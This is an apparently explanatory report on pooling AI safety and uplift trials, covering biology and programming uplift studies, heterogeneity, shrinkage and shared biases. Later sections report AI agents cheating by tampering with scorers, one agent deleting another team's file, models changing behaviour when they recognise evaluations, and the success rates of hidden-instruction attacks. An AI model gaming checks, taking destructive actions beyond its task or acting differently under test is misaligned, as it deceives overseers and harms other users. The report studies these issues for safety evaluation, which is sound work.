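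Trials still differ in many ways. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies, whose samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000. Some control groups had only basic internet search, while others had human experts or other software. This difference alone can change the result. If 30% of people succeed with AI, 20% with a search engine and 30% with an expert's help, the same model has a risk ratio of 1.5 in a trial that compares it with search and 1.0 in a trial that compares it with an expert.

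Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and the model can change during a study. One researcher noticed a model refusing more requests after an update. Another complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. Some trials test a model with its safeguards switched off, and others test the public version. These differences would all increase tau.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

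The largest laboratory trial took place at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

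The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The trial was planned around success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Nine successes in total were too few to estimate AI's effect on the main outcome with much precision.

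Success on individual tasks was more common, and people with AI did better on four of the five. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a hierarchical model with partial pooling, which moves each task's estimate towards the overall average, and imprecise estimates furthest. The model also allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a new task of the same general kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that AI helps. For the three core tasks, it was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses far more of the data.

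An ordinary meta-analysis of the five published task results gives a different answer:

| Task | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preliminary) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 64% |
| 2 (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 27% |
| 3 (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 4% |
| 4 (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 3% |
| 5 (follow-up) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 2% |

Q is 2.9, below the 4 expected by chance, so the estimate of tau is zero. The pooled risk ratio is 1.11, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.27.

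Task 1 dominates this average because most people passed it. About 78% of the control group succeeded, so the task's risk ratio could not have exceeded about 1.3 even if everyone with AI had passed. Hong and colleagues' model uses the log-odds scale, which has no such ceiling, and one easy task doesn't determine its result. The ordinary calculation also treats the five results as independent, although the same people attempted all five tasks.

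Anyone pooling this trial with others would have to pick one of these figures, 0.79, 1.11, 1.32 or 1.42, and they would give different impressions. It would be best to choose before seeing any results.

### The other laboratory trial and developers' own trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt at a three-day task, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. The risk ratio is 3.0, with an approximate interval of 0.45 to 20.

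Everyone who failed could try again, and four of the five people with AI eventually succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the control group, but its description of the two attempts accounts for only two. The risk ratio after both attempts is therefore either 1.3 or 2.0. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more similar.

Pooling the first-attempt result with Active Site's main outcome gives an average risk ratio of 1.27. With only two trials, the Hartung-Knapp interval runs from 0.0004 to about 4,300. The two results are so imprecise that chance could easily explain the large difference between them.

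The effect was much larger on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Anyone pooling this figure has to know whether it is a ratio of accuracies (a risk ratio) or an odds ratio. If the control group got 20% right, a risk ratio of 4.16 means that the AI group got 83% right, while an odds ratio of 4.16 means that it got only 51% right, which is a risk ratio of about 2.5. Even with the right conversion, the pooled average would mix effects on hands-on skill with effects on answering questions.

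Developers' own trials often measure different outcomes. Anthropic reported that PhD-level experts with access to Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning exercise as people with only the internet. In a later trial of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of 1.73. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 included 50 experts and 50 students. OpenAI reported average accuracy gains of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students on a ten-point scale.

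A ratio of scores depends on how many easy points the marking scheme includes. If 0.30 of each score in the Mythos Preview trial came from points that everyone earned, removing those points would leave scores of 0.34 and 0.07 and raise the ratio from 1.7 to 4.9, even though the participants' performance was the same.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Effect and 95% interval | Ready to pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
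| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing core laboratory tasks | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Yes |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Completing a laboratory task | Risk ratio 3.0 (0.45 to 20) | Yes, but tiny |
| Zhang | Novices | Accuracy on computer tasks | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Only as a risk ratio, and for a different skill |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | PhD-level experts | Score for a plan | 1.97 times the control score | No, different scale |
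| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33 biologists | Score for a plan | 0.64 and 0.37 | No, different scale |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Marks out of ten | +0.88 and +0.25 | No, different scale |

The biology trials therefore provide only two comparable results, and even a rough pooled analysis needs at least three to be worthwhile. To add the developers' trials, an analyst would need the number of people, the average score and the standard deviation of scores in each group. Dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation puts results from different marking schemes on one scale, and multiplying by about 1.81 gives an approximate log odds ratio. For Mythos Preview, the odds ratio would be about 12 if the standard deviation were 0.2, and about 5 if it were 0.3. Developers could also agree on a pass mark in advance and report how many people in each group reached it.

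### Pooling three estimates of programmers' speed

METR's trials of programmers do share a scale. In the first, 16 experienced open-source programmers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports two estimates from a second trial that began in August 2025, one for ten people from the original trial and one for 47 new recruits.

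| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Log time ratio | Standard error | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.174 | 0.079 | 37% |
| Second trial, returning participants | −18% | −38% to +9% | −0.198 | 0.144 | 23% |
| Second trial, new participants | −4% | −15% to +9% | −0.041 | 0.063 | 40% |

Each standard error is the width of the interval on the log scale divided by 3.92. Q is 7.02, compared with the 2 expected by chance, so I² is 72%. The DerSimonian-Laird formula gives τ² = (7.02 − 2)/260.7 = 0.0193, so τ is 0.139. The pooled log ratio is 0.001, which corresponds to a 0.1% change in time.

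The usual 95% interval for this average is −17% to +21%, and the Hartung-Knapp interval is −36% to +55%. The prediction interval has only one degree of freedom and runs from 88% less time to more than eight times as much, which covers almost any result a new trial could produce.

Even the average is hard to interpret. The same organisation ran both trials, and the estimates aren't fully independent because ten people took part in both. The calculation shows how to combine three trials, but "no effect" poorly describes how AI affects programmers in late 2026.

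### Borrowing a value for tau

One way to narrow such a wide prediction interval is to use information about tau from fields with many more trials. The analyst uses how much results varied in earlier meta-analyses to set a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of tau is before seeing the new data.

This works even with a single trial, which by itself contains no information about how much trials differ. Suppose tau were known, and nothing else were known about the average effect. The squared uncertainty about the true effect in a repeat trial would then be

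s² + 2τ².

Here s is the standard error of the first trial. The heterogeneity counts twice because the true effects in the first trial and the repeat may each differ from the average.

For METR's first trial, s is 0.079. If tau is zero, the range is the trial's own interval, +2% to +39%. If tau is 0.22, the range is −37% to +123%, and if tau is 0.31, it is −50% to +185%.

Those two values of tau are the averages that a reanalysis of METR's first trial found in medical and economic trials, respectively. The medical figure came from 276 meta-analyses, but the economic one came from only six. The reanalysis treated tau as uncertain and ran two versions for each source. One used only the heterogeneity. The other also used how widely average effects vary from one subject to another, which made very large effects less plausible.

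| Source | What it supplied | Average effect on time, 95% range | Effect in a repeat trial, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Tau only | −37% to +132% | −58% to +230% |
| Medicine | Tau and spread of average effects | −29% to +70% | −50% to +143% |
| Economics | Tau only | −56% to +193% | −71% to +351% |
| Economics | Tau and spread of average effects | −34% to +82% | −58% to +181% |

In the reanalysis's detailed output, −55% to +193% is the range for the average effect in the third row, although the headline presents it as the range for plausible repeat results. The range for a repeat under the same assumptions is wider. In every version of the reanalysis, including one with a deliberately vague prior, the chance that AI slows people down on average was between 66% and 79%. The first trial was therefore only modest evidence of a general slowdown, even before AI models improved.

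Both of METR's later estimates fall outside the first trial's interval but well inside every range in the table. This gives some support for allowing for heterogeneity, though ranges this wide would have fit almost any later result.

With three estimates, the prediction interval runs from −88% to more than +700%. Fixing tau at the medical average of 0.22 gives an interval of −40% to +65%, and fixing it at the economic average of 0.31 gives −52% to +101%. These ranges are narrow enough to discuss, but most of the improvement comes from the borrowed value, and treating tau as known makes them somewhat too narrow.

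#### Does medical heterogeneity apply to AI?

An estimate of between-trial variation taken from medicine may well be too small for AI trials. Trials in a medical meta-analysis often test the same drug or similar ones, and a drug's chemistry stays the same between trials, whereas AI trials test models that developers replace within months. The reanalysis also raises the concern that the effect could vary much more as AI moves from helping with a task to doing all of it. A programmer who checks an AI's suggestions may save a little time or lose some, but one who can hand over the whole task may save nearly all the time it would have taken.

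A tau of 0.22 for log odds ratios doesn't describe the same amount of variation as a tau of 0.22 for log time ratios, so an analyst who borrows an estimate of tau from other studies has to use studies on a comparable scale or convert the estimate first.

Anyone who ignores other fields and applies one trial's confidence interval to other programmers, tasks and tools is in effect assuming that tau is zero, which is less believable than the value from medicine. A sensible analysis would show results for the values of tau from medicine and economics, and for considerably larger values. As comparable AI trials accumulate, estimates of tau from those trials should replace the borrowed values.

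### Trials that age

AI trials go out of date faster than drug trials, and one from 2025 describes models that few people would choose today. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The Active Site trial began to go out of date while it was still running, because four new frontier models launched in that time, according to a METR post on the trial's lessons. Participants gained access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through.

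In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task included a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt. Twelve succeeded at the whole task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

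Mistakes by mid-2025 models caused some of these failures, and 2026 models no longer make those mistakes. Suppose a newer model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, and the risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.75. This guess is optimistic, because people who chose bad plans may also have been worse at laboratory work. But a change that large would matter more than most of the statistical choices described above.

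#### Can model date be a covariate?

Meta-regression could in principle handle ageing by letting the average effect vary with the model's date, just as it let a sepsis tool's accuracy vary with a hospital's sepsis rate. METR's three estimates are enough to try this, because one group is from early 2025 and two are from later.

Pooling the two later estimates gives a 6% reduction in time. Their pooled time ratio is 21% lower than the first trial's, with an interval of 5% to 35%. Allowing for date reduces Q from 7.0 to 1.0 and the estimate of tau from 0.139 to almost zero, so date appears to explain nearly all the heterogeneity.

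But the study's pay and recruitment changed along with the AI tools. METR cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour and recruited from a wider range of projects. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part. Becker and colleagues consider the later data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and think the true effect is probably larger.

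An example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose AI reduces the time by 5% on four tasks in five and by 75% on the fifth, which nobody submits because it would be too unpleasant to do by hand. The trial would find a 5% reduction, but the average over all tasks, on the log scale, would be 27%. As AI improves, people hold back more tasks, so the bias grows over time and a regression on date would underestimate progress. More trials with the same design would make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

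Release date also captures changes other than model improvement, since people become more skilled at using AI over time and the control group's ordinary software may gain AI features. A model's score on a fixed set of tasks would probably be a better covariate, because two models released in the same month can differ greatly. But if every trial tested only the newest model, neither covariate would separate the effect of better models from that of more experienced users.

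Comparing models directly within one trial separates the effect of the model from differences between trials. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups worked at the same time, so changes in pay, recruitment or general familiarity with AI can't explain the difference. Because METR set the task, participants also couldn't hold back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for.

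This comparison has no group without AI, so it measures a different effect from the earlier trials and can't be averaged with them. It could still be linked to them through a trial comparing Opus 4.6 with no AI, a method called network meta-analysis. If that trial found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as working without AI, the implied figure for Fable 5 would be 1.2 × 1.8, or about 2.2. The squared standard errors of the two log ratios add, so each extra link makes the result less certain. The calculation also assumes that both comparisons would hold for the same people and tasks.

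Developers could make such links much stronger by including one older model in every new trial. Its results would show how much outcomes change when the AI stays the same, which would help separate those changes from what the newer model's improvement adds. Developers would need to keep an exact version of the older model available, which Paskov and colleagues list among the solutions researchers proposed.

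Most of the Active Site trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, which makes cost less of an obstacle to testing more models. METR's post describes adding another model as straightforward once participants have been recruited, though each extra group would still need enough people to give a useful standard error. The post proposes running trials about twice a year, so a meta-regression would have only four dates after two years. Until then, the most recent well-run trial is likely to be a better guide to current models than an average that treats several older trials as equally relevant.

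## What does pooling do to the developer with the most worrying result?

Pooling can make the developer with the most worrying result look safer than it did in its own test. An average across developers may hide that developer's result completely. A random-effects model can also produce a revised estimate for each developer, which lowers the highest results. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling. It usually makes a set of estimates more accurate as a whole, but it can be badly wrong about a developer that really is unusual.

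### How far an estimate moves

Suppose the five invented trials each tested a different developer's model, and the task was a step in making a weapon. Trial D, with a risk ratio of 2.46, would be the one to worry about. The shrunken estimate for site i is

Bᵢμ + (1 − Bᵢ)yᵢ, with Bᵢ = sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + τ²).

B is the share of an estimate's variance that comes from sampling error. If a site had no sampling error, B would be 0 and its estimate would not change. If tau were 0, B would be 1 and every site would get the overall mean. For trial D, B is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0246), or 0.785, so its log risk ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.785 × 0.353 + 0.215 × 0.90 = 0.47.

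| Trial | Reported risk ratio | B | Risk ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| B | 1.65 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| C | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.31 |
| D | 2.46 | 0.79 | 1.60 |
| E | 1.49 | 0.62 | 1.45 |

This is justified because sampling error makes reported estimates more spread out than the true values. The highest estimate in a group is therefore more likely than the others to be too high by chance.

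Shrinkage could reverse a safety decision. Suppose a developer had to add safeguards once its risk ratio reached 2. Based on trial D's data alone, the chance that its true risk ratio is above 2 is about 75%. After shrinkage, with the mean and tau fixed at their estimates, the chance is about 5%.

The size of the adjustment depends on tau, and five sites are too few to estimate tau precisely. Trial D's shrunken risk ratio would be 1.38 if tau were 0, the lower end of its confidence interval, and 2.33 if tau were 0.86, the upper end.

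Shrinkage also depends on how much testing the site did. If trial D had found the same ratio with nine times as many participants, and the mean and tau had stayed the same, shrinkage would have lowered the ratio only to 2.10. A developer with a bad result therefore looks safer after shrinkage if it ran a small trial than if it ran a large one.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives a real example of this effect, using rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate was 29% above what its residents' ages would predict, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced the excess to 3.5%, and the city dropped from first place to twelfth. Another city was 21% above its expected rate, with a standard error of only 4 points. Its excess shrank only to 19%, and it moved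 into first place.

A regulator could counter the incentive by setting a minimum amount of testing. This is easy for a simple success rate, because a developer can run enough tasks and attempts to bring B close to zero. It is much harder for trials with human participants.

### Why the total error falls

Shrinkage has a stronger justification than the random-effects model alone. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule for estimating three or more quantities at once. If there are k estimates, each with a sampling variance of 1, the rule replaces yᵢ with

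m + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(yᵢ − m),

where m is any guess fixed in advance and S is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and m. The expected total squared error is lower than for the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. If m happens to be exactly right for every site, the expected total is 2 instead of k. The fraction (k − 2)/S does the same job as B, but the rule calculates it from the data.

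The guarantee doesn't require exchangeability and holds even if the quantities are unrelated. But it covers only the total error across sites, so small gains in accuracy at the other sites can outweigh a large loss at one.

Efron and Morris tested a version of the rule on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (hits divided by attempts) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The rule moved every player's average 79% of the way to the group mean, on a transformed scale where each average had a sampling variance of about 1. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players.

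One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. Clemente started with an average of .400. The rule predicted .290 for the rest of the season, and he hit .346. So the raw average was .054 too high and the shrunken one was .056 too low, which makes them almost equally bad by squared error. If these were rates of dangerous behaviour, however, the raw figure would be a false alarm, while the shrunken figure would miss a danger.

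#### Which sites lose accuracy?

If the mean and tau are known, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate for a site with true value θ is

B²(θ − μ)² + (1 − B)²s².

The left-hand term is the error from pulling the estimate towards the mean, and the right-hand term is the remaining sampling error. The raw estimate's expected squared error is s², so shrinkage increases the expected squared error when the site's true value is further from the mean than √(s² + 2τ²).

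For trial D that distance is 0.373, so shrinkage makes the estimate worse if the true risk ratio is above 2.07 or below 0.98. Under the fitted normal model, fewer than 2% of sites are that far from the mean, which is why shrinkage does well on average. But if a site counts as dangerous when its true risk ratio is 2 or more, shrinkage makes the estimate worse for more than half of the dangerous sites under that model.

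Efron and Morris calculate that the rule could make one player's expected squared error up to 4.6 times as high as the raw average would, and that this maximum grows roughly in proportion to the number of players.

Shrinkage also raises low estimates, which can usefully warn a developer that a reassuring result may be partly luck. Thurman Munson had the second-lowest average of the 18 players at the start of the season, .178, and the second-highest for the rest of it, .316. The shrinkage rule predicted .244, which nearly halved the error of using his early average as the prediction. In the invented trials, shrinkage similarly raises the risk ratio for trial A from 1.11 to 1.29.

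### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

Suppose failing to add safeguards to a dangerous model is c times as bad as adding them to a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is pc without safeguards and 1 − p with them. Safeguards are therefore worth adding when p is above 1/(1 + c).

After shrinkage, Trial D's probability of danger is about 5.5%. Safeguards would therefore be worthwhile if a missed danger were more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the best single estimate, 1.60, is well below the danger line of 2. For weapons of mass destruction, a ratio of 17 seems low. So shrinkage need not lead to lenient decisions if the regulator uses the probability of danger rather than just comparing the shrunken estimate with the line.

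But that probability is only as reliable as its assumptions. The most doubtful are that the sites are exchangeable and that their true values follow a normal distribution.

### Are developers exchangeable?

Exchangeability can fail only because of something the analyst knows before seeing the results. A high result alone doesn't justify exempting a site from shrinkage, since luck can also produce high results.

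Analysts know a lot about AI developers before seeing their results. Some developers train much larger models than others. Some put filters around their models, and some release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets users remove safeguards. An analyst who knew that trial D tested an open-weight model and the other four tested closed ones would have good reason to expect a higher result from D. Pulling D's result towards the average of the closed models would then be a mistake.

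The same problem arises in the baseball example. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, but the rule used only the first 45 attempts.

#### Adding what is known

The most direct remedy is to add covariates. In a meta-regression, each estimate shrinks towards the value predicted from its site's covariates instead of towards the overall mean.

With only five sites, adding a covariate can stop one site's result from shrinking at all. If D is the only open-weight model and the analyst adds open weights as a covariate, the regression fits D perfectly and its risk ratio stays at 2.46. The other four results are then so similar that the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau falls to zero, and all four risk ratios shrink to 1.30. D's risk ratio is therefore 1.60 without the covariate and 2.46 with it. Almost any site has some feature that the others lack, so analysts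 should choose covariates before they see the results.

#### Allowing for extreme sites

Another remedy is to replace the normal distribution of true values with one that makes extreme sites more likely. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) points out that the normal model shrinks equally precise estimates toward the mean by the same proportion, however extreme they are. Increasing tau would reduce the shrinkage of exceptional sites, but also of ordinary ones.

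Two alternatives to the normal model pull distant estimates less strongly towards the mean. With a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails than the normal, the pull stops growing once an estimate is far enough away. With a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are thicker still, the pull eventually fades, so a very distant estimate stays almost where it was. Both shrink estimates near the centre slightly more than the normal model does.

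Pericchi and Perez also show that switching from a normal to a Cauchy distribution gives exactly the same estimates as keeping the normal one and counting errors more heavily when a site's true value is far from the average. The extra weight applies in both directions, so it protects an unusually safe site as much as an unusually dangerous one.

For trial D, a Cauchy distribution with the same median and quartiles as the fitted normal distribution gives a risk ratio of 1.73 instead of 1.60. The chance that the true value is above 2 changes far more, from about 5% to about 23%. Safeguards would then be worthwhile if a missed danger were just over three times as bad as a false alarm. With nine times as many participants, the Cauchy estimate would be 2.37 and the normal estimate 2.10. Five sites are too few to tell which distribution is right, so a regulator should look at the results under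 both.

#### Limiting the movement

A simpler option is to cap how far any estimate can move. Efron and Morris had proposed such caps in an earlier paper as a compromise between raw and shrunken estimates. In the baseball data, the original rule moved Clemente's average by 1.56 standard errors. With a cap of 0.68 standard errors, his predicted average was .351, close to the actual .346. The cap also reduced the largest possible expected squared error for a single player from 4.6 times that of the raw estimate to about 1.5 times, while keeping 80% of the expected overall improvement.

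However, the cap made the prediction for Munson worse, because it stopped his misleadingly low average from rising far enough. The prediction fell from .244 to .218, while the actual figure was .316. A regulator worried mainly about missing dangers could cap only downward movements, so that high results would fall only a little and low ones could still rise freely. The estimates would then be too high on average, but the regulator may find that acceptable. Under the same 0.68 cap, trial D's risk ratio would be about 2.0, although the right cap for five unequal trials would differ somewhat.

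Whichever method an analyst chooses, the report should give each developer's raw estimate and standard error next to the shrunken value. Readers can then see how much a reassuring figure depends on other developers' tests. A regulator can also use the raw results to decide whom to test again. When a result is worrying but imprecise, retesting is often better than arguing over how much to shrink it.

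### The average, the next site and the worst site

The pooled mean risk ratio in the five-trial example is 1.42, which suggests moderate help with the task. A regulator considering a sixth developer may care more about the exceedance probability, which is the chance that that developer's model passes a danger threshold.

A new site's true risk ratio has roughly a 9% chance of being above 2, about a 40% chance of being above 1.5, and about a 2% chance of being above 3. For the first figure, the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which is 0.340 above the pooled mean. Dividing that difference by √(τ² + SE²), or 0.196, gives 1.73, and a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 1.73 about 9% of the time.

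Most of the 9% reflects uncertainty about the mean and tau. If both were known to equal their estimates, the chance would be 1.5%. If tau were at the lower or upper end of its confidence interval, the chance would be about 1% or 39%. The 9% figure is still more useful than the mean for licensing decisions, because it estimates the chance of the event the regulator wants to prevent.

The chance that at least one developer has a high risk ratio also grows with the number of developers. If 9% of all developers were known to have a risk ratio above 2, the chance of finding at least one among ten new developers would be 61%. The actual chance is lower, because the uncertainty about the mean and tau affects all ten together.

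When attackers can choose among models, the most dangerous model matters most. But the highest raw estimate overstates how dangerous that model is, and the error grows with the number of developers. If five developers all had a true risk ratio of 1.42 and a standard error of 0.20, the highest of their five results would typically be about 1.8. With 20 such developers it would be about 2.1, past the danger line, even though all the models were equally dangerous. Shrinkage corrects this error, so a regulator shouldn't rely on raw results alone either.

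The pooled mean can inform decisions such as whether to fund defences against a threat that comes from the whole industry, but not whether to approve a particular model. Even the exceedance probability is only a stopgap until someone tests that model.

### What an average cheating rate would conceal

Results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, vary far more than those of the invented trials. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The test uses 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan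 tested all 20 models itself, so differences between developers' testing procedures can't explain the gaps.

| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
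| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Twelve of the 20 cheating rates, including the lowest and the highest, average about 20%. Averaging them on the log-odds scale and converting back gives about 12%. A company that saw only these averages would not know that one available model cheats in fewer than 1 run in 100 and another in more than 6 in 10. Reporting that two of the 20 models cheated in more than half of their runs is a better warning than either average.

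Shrinkage would do little harm here because the models differ so much. Even if we counted each of the 25 scenarios as a single attempt, the standard error for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be only about 10 percentage points, and shrinkage on the log-odds scale would lower its rate from 62.8% to about 59%. The danger is publishing the average without the individual results.

The results also cast doubt on treating each developer as one site. Google's models range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google submitted the average of those two, 35%, it would describe neither model. An analyst would do better to treat each model as a separate unit and estimate from the data how similar models from the same developer are.

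A covariate for open weights would help predict a model's cheating rate, but not reliably, since the two worst models are both closed. It would leave much of the variation unexplained and give a misleadingly low prediction for Grok 4.7.

A developer that does badly on one test may do well on another. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网, gives success rates for attacks that hide malicious instructions in ordinary content. The lowest was 2.3%, against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the highest was 94.3%, against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

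## Which errors can shared summaries hide?

An error that affects every site equally, like the wrong file name in one of the joint hacking tasks, doesn't show up in tau, so the pooled interval can be narrow and wrong. Summaries can also hide mistakes by automated graders and results that a developer chose not to publish. Some remedies let developers keep their transcripts private, but most of these still require an outsider to read a sample.

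### When every site makes the same error

Suppose site i reports yᵢ = θᵢ + δ + eᵢ, where θᵢ is its true value, eᵢ is sampling error and δ is a bias that every site shares. Using bars for averages across sites,

ȳ = θ̄ + δ + ē

yᵢ − ȳ = (θᵢ − θ̄) + (eᵢ − ē).

If every site's estimate has the same bias δ, the average is also off by δ, but each site's distance from the average stays the same. Q, I-squared and tau depend only on those distances and the standard errors, so a shared bias does not change them. If the true values are equal across sites, tau is zero however large δ is.

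Suppose five developers each test their own model on 40 hacking tasks. Each model would succeed at 40% of the tasks with good elicitation, but every developer uses too small a token budget and finds 30%. Each developer's 95% interval is 16% to 44%, which includes the correct 40%, but pooling all five results narrows the interval to 24% to 36%, which excludes it.

An analyst can allow for a shared bias by widening the interval. If the analyst judges that the bias could go in either direction, with a standard deviation of ω points, the standard error of the mean becomes √(SE² + ω²). In the example, SE is 3.2 points, and setting ω to 5 widens the interval to 18–42%. The pooled data contain no information about ω, so the analyst needs outside evidence, such as a retest of one model with a much larger budget.

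#### Weak elicitation

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Published evaluations often allow far fewer, such as about 64,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 1 million on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Larger budgets substantially improved performance on both tests and on cybersecurity tasks.

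Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of each new generation of models by more than the last. If developers all kept the same budget for years, their pooled mean would understate the industry's progress, and a small tau would not rule this out.

Small losses in elicitation can also compound. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, calculates that if nine aspects of elicitation each preserve 95% of a model's capability, 63% remains (0.95⁹). If each preserves 90%, 39% remains. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent. The paper calls this a simplification because strength in one aspect can compensate for weakness in another.

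#### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site, reporting on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

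That figure doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the same complaint about Anthropic's own report on the model. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, a judge linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested, but the report gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

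Current evidence is mixed on whether models behave better in evaluations than in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that adding a line about a benchmark of agent behaviour to the prompt cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed success rates substantially, and a wrong description had the opposite effect to a correct one.

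Awareness can also create differences between models. In peralice's experiment, the same added line lowered the older Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, so the gap between the two models was 23 points without the line and 46 with it. A random-effects meta-analysis would include the extra gap in tau, although the models might differ much less in ordinary use.

#### Risks that nobody tests for

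If every developer omits the same risk, the pooled result omits it too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only known risks that their designers defined in advance, while two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, so a typical harm rate counts a mildly rude answer and useful weapons advice equally.

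### Results that developers leave out

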